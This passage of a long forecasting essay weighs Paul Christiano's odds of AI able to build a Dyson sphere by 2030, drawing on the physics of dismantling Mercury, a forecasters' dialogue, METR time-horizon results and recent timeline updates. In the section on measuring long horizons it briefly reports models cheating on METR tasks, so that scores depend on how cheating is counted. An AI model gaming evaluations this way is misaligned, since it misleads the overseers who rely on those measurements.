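The remaining doublings have to happen in space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation with full automation could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The panels power machines that launch material into space, where factories make it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury to launch more material. In this plan, a third of the sunlight the collectors catch arrives as useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to launch material. Half the planet's mass goes into collectors, and processing the material and putting it in orbit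 takes five years.

On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four. The planet's size hardly affects the timeline, because one square kilometre of panels collects enough energy in five years to lift material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. At that rate, about six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Nearly all the time is spent waiting for new collectors to start working.

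A shorter processing time would therefore help a lot. A rough calculation suggests that, to finish in two years with everything else unchanged, processing would have to take one to two months instead of five years. For comparison, Mercury takes 88 days to orbit the Sun. The calculation also starts with the panels already in place, and the standard low-energy route from Earth to Mercury takes about three and a half months even when the planets line up.

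*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that heat limits how quickly the planet can be dismantled, even with faster factories. Lifting its material produces a lot of heat. If the Sun's entire output ended up as heat on Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. At 4,000 kelvin, the planet can radiate only about 10²¹ watts. Even if the machines released no more energy as heat than they used to lift material, dismantling all of Mercury would take about 50 years at that temperature, and more than 800 years at 2,000 kelvin, when its rock melts.

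The best way around this is to use much less of the planet. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for iron half a millimetre thick, but expected the real collectors to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a network of struts. The films alone would take only about 0.1% of Mercury's mass. Lifting twice that amount, to allow for waste, would take nearly three years at 2,000 kelvin. Builders could also mine asteroids, which shed heat more easily because they are spread out.

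On these numbers, finishing a swarm within two years of AI that can do human jobs looks close to impossible, because each stage would have to run near its physical limit, with almost no time for building the first factories or travelling to Mercury. Gaining the ability to build one in that time is less far-fetched, but AI would still have to do decades of engineering in months, and whoever controlled the land, factories and launch sites would have to allow it.

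### The half that people skip

Others share Christiano's assumption of a short gap. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra predicting that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Its essay accepts that AI might improve very quickly once it automates AI research, and objects only to the assumption that the resulting brilliant AI workers would soon produce finished technology.

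Economists have studied how AI would affect growth, but Epoch AI argues that a GDP growth rate doesn't tell anyone when a particular technology will arrive. Some people point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which shows that physical things can multiply quickly but is weak evidence about factories. Epoch AI considers Armstrong and Sandberg's kind of analysis the closest to what it wants, except that they didn't specify the number or speed of AI workers. Binder's solar grid is the only public example it knows of that starts from explicit assumptions about AI.

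A second objection is that nobody can predict technology this far ahead. Epoch AI gives two counterexamples. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes. The examples also support a weaker conclusion than Christiano needs, because both men only had to show that something could work, not how soon anyone would build it.

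The essay's reply to people who say superintelligence is too strange to model is more useful here. It sets a minimum for what superintelligence could do without modeling it. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Applying this to a Dyson sphere would mean working out what such a workforce could build, from today's factories through the eight or so doublings that fit on Earth and then out to Mercury or the asteroids. Binder's work covers the energy supply for the part on Earth, and Armstrong and Sandberg start with panels already on Mercury. Christiano's two years also has to include getting from industry on Earth to those first panels.

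## How others responded and what has happened since

Few people have responded in print to Christiano's two figures, apart from Patel, who called them "relatively modest". Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a March 2024 survey of notable predictions, omits Christiano from its summary table but includes forecasts that can be compared with his. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-term questions) put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, and the median AI expert put it at 9%. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers collectively put the chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Christiano's 15% by 2030 was for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, which should come later than either of these milestones.

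### A dialogue ten days later

The closest thing to a reply was Habryka's *AI Timelines*, which came out ten days after the episode. It was a three-hour written dialogue between Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Cotra, who is married to Christiano, listed him among the people whose past views on AI had held up better than her own. She said he puts more weight than she or Kokotajlo does on things being hard, annoying and slow, which had left him with timelines similar to hers in 2020 and maybe a bit longer by 2023. She didn't mention the podcast, so she was probably describing his views in general.

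Judging by their numbers, Christiano's timelines were not clearly longer than Cotra's. She gave about a 25% chance to AI that could be a drop-in replacement for 99% of remote jobs within three or four years, the same probability Christiano got by multiplying his two 50% estimates. In 2022 she had given transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2040. Christiano's 15% and 40% for the same years are close to that, and his milestone was harder to reach.

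Habryka asked all three for their probabilities on when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. He also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. This is the closest published match to Patel's question, but it involves far less energy than a Dyson sphere would capture, since a thousandfold increase would bring energy use to about 12% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

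Kokotajlo's median for the energy question was 2031. Erdil's was 2177, which is beyond the range of the graph in *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo's two medians were about four years apart, and Erdil's more than a century. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, allowed twice as long as Christiano's two years to reach a far lower level of energy use. But he expected most of the growth to come late. He later explained that he had in mind AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three more years. With growth like that, the ability to build a Dyson sphere might come soon after a thousandfold increase in energy use.

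Readers of the dialogue were as divided as the participants. One put the chance of a thousandfold increase in energy use within 10 to 20 years below 0.1%, because energy use had never doubled in much less than 20 years and a power plant takes five to ten years to build. But that record comes from economies that depend on human workers, so it is weak evidence about one that doesn't. Another reader replied that literal Dyson spheres were quite plausible within five years of AGI, provided nobody restricted growth. This assumes very fast industrial growth, which still needs to be explained.

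### Should wild conclusions count against an argument?

Erdil distrusts arguments that lead to wild conclusions, particularly those predicting a thousandfold rise in energy use. He said one can tell a compelling story about why such a rise might happen within 10 or 20 years, but also one about why it won't, and he found it hard to judge how convincing these stories should be. He compared his caution to betting less than your own model implies you should, because the model has a good chance of being wrong.

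Kokotajlo thought how wild a conclusion sounds is a fairly poor guide to whether it's true. He preferred to build models and have people with different views argue about them.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, he would think the best of the models had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he would roughly agree with Cotra about when remote jobs would be automated. If the models were wrong in important ways, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so he would expect a much longer wait. Overall, he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Kokotajlo asked why the engineering should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than 300 or 3. Erdil answered that he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition.

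His caution applies more strongly to the Dyson sphere than to remote jobs, because Christiano needed to be right about both AI and industrial growth. If someone gave each part of the argument a 50% chance of being importantly wrong, and expected no Dyson sphere by 2040 if either was, Christiano's 40% would fall to 10%. That is probably too harsh, since Christiano had already allowed for being wrong about AI and the calculation would count some of the same doubt twice. But Kokotajlo's alternative wasn't really available for industrial growth, which hardly anyone had modelled in 2023.

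The three also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo thought that people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but that forecasts extrapolated from a trend shouldn't get the same correction. He would add about three years to a forecast, whereas Erdil would multiply the wait. Christiano had no trend in useful intellectual work to extrapolate in 2023, so even by Kokotajlo's rule he had reason to expect delays. Cotra shared Christiano's view that allowing for delays matters more over short periods. Asked why uncertainty should push a forecast past four years but not past twenty, she said there are many more examples of big, difficult changes to society happening in twenty years than in four.

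### Kokotajlo's test scenario

Kokotajlo then wrote a fast scenario and asked how each stage would change everyone's probability of AGI by 2027. The scenario wasn't his prediction, though his median was only about a year later.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
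| Mid-2024: developers turn it into a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently on its first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all of a company's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Cotra's probability rises fairly evenly, while most of Erdil's increase comes in the last row. Erdil thought that an AI doing nearly all the work of an AI lab would almost have to be AGI, but that he might hardly change his mind if it could automate only the research and not the rest of the lab's work. In a later comment, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly the mid-2025 stage, a few months late.

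Other forecasts in the dialogue were too slow. In Erdil's median scenario, individual AI companies would be making about $30 billion a year after ten years, and AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five. In early 2025, a reader noted that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, OpenAI would reach Erdil's figure in 2026. The reader also expected Olympiad gold within months. Erdil reduced his median for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30, partly because of the revenue, but he thought progress on coherence and agency had stayed on trend. In April 2025, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he still put full automation about 30 years away and was unimpressed by people who extrapolate to 2027 or 2030.

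Cotra shortened her timelines substantially. AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take a person a few hours. But she had expected an agent good enough to book her flights and restaurants by then, and she was still getting almost no use out of AI. If such an agent had also arrived, she said, her timelines would have been as short as Kokotajlo's.

### Tasks that take a week

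Christiano said he would revise his forecast based on what each larger model can do and how much economic value AI produces. The best-known measure of what models can do is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

When Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil held their dialogue, agents were starting to manage tasks that take a person a few minutes. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will reach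 a working month (167 hours) in about the middle of 2027, after just over two more doublings. That is well before the 2030 date in Kwa's projection, and within the period in which Christiano's forecast required AI to start doing human jobs.

This progress also bears on Christiano's worry that the compute needed for training might rise in proportion to the length of the task. Going from five minutes to 40 hours is a 480-fold increase, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. Even in his worst case, developers could have achieved that within the five orders of magnitude of effective compute he was imagining. So the progress is some evidence for short timelines, but it doesn't show that long tasks take little compute to learn.

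Part of the increase was also easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily each time the length doubles. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the same pattern holds for longer tasks, the harder part of the progress since 2023 is the 80-fold increase from half an hour to a 40-hour week.

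Long horizons are also difficult to measure. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks, and the November update added longer ones. Estimates can also depend on how cheating is scored. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, but if it counted as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, or more than a month and a half of work (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

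METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice. Many jobs consist mostly of work that is hard to check in this way, which is the main reason not to treat a week-long time horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job.

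Christiano defined his GPT-6 by its effective compute, so a model with that name may not be the one he described. In the dialogue, Erdil guessed that better algorithms double effective compute about once a year, and the other two agreed. Three years at that rate would multiply effective compute by eight, so a model would still need about 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations of actual training to meet Christiano's description. If today's models used less than that, they have reached week-long tasks with less compute than he allowed for, which would be a reason to raise his 50%.

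### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Evidence that AI can do useful intellectual work has grown considerably since 2023, particularly in AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used confidential information to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and found no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop it.

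Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR said much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence for themselves, though METR was free to share its overall conclusions.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In Christiano's picture of people and AI working together, AI would then be doing about 41% of the work. The remaining work probably includes a lot of the judgement that AI lacked in METR's tests, so reaching the 90% needed for a tenfold speed-up could take longer than the recent pace suggests.

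Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, is more alarmed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require a software-only explosion or something close to it, which Christiano had given a 50-50 chance. The Anthropic results make such an explosion more likely, but they don't test it directly, because Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed.

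Forecasters are also trying to use Christiano's other kind of evidence, economic value. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried two new ways to estimate how much effective compute it would take before the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. One was based on AI revenue and the other, which they preferred, on how much AI speeds up programmers. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but it can grow quickly while AI only helps people with their jobs, so it isn't quite the trend Christiano had in mind.

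### Current forecasts

Forecasters have shortened their timelines since 2023, but few give probabilities for a Dyson sphere. Most current forecasts are about the AI that would have to come first.

| Forecast | What it is for | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, October 2023 | A drop-in replacement for human workers within about four years, before deductions for slowdowns | 25% |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
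| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if developers don't slow down | about 33% |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its estimate is easy to compare with Christiano's 25% from 2023, since both are for about the end of 2027 and neither allows for slowdowns. Applying Christiano's two-fifths cut to the group's 35–65% would give a 21–39% chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere by 2030. Christiano's forecast for superintelligence is near the bottom of the group's range, although the milestones and dates differ slightly.

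These probabilities could easily change again. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. At that time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, the whole group expected it in 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their simpler extrapolations also give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one model, but most of these extrapolations start from the same evidence about Anthropic.

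Scott Alexander, a blogger who follows the group's work closely, is more cautious. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and how long the next steps will take. One of these steps is AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year if given control of labs and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this will follow within two years of AI that can do most knowledge work, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty. Christiano put this gap at about two years. Among the recent forecasts in the table, Alexander's gives the most detailed estimate of it.

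Combining Alexander's two sets of numbers gives a rough check on Christiano's. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when it starts, the chance of such AI is somewhat above 6% (0.25 × 0.25) by the start of 2030 and a little over 25% by 2040. Both are well below Christiano's 15% and 40%, even though Alexander wrote nearly three years later and his milestone doesn't require any of the Dyson sphere's infrastructure. His views probably imply higher figures than these, because self-improvement that brought the first AI early would also shorten the gap. But most of the difference from Christiano's forecast comes from the gap. Alexander thinks that however intelligent the AI is, technology may need years of tinkering at each level before anyone can reach the next, and Christiano's 2030 forecast doesn't allow time for that.
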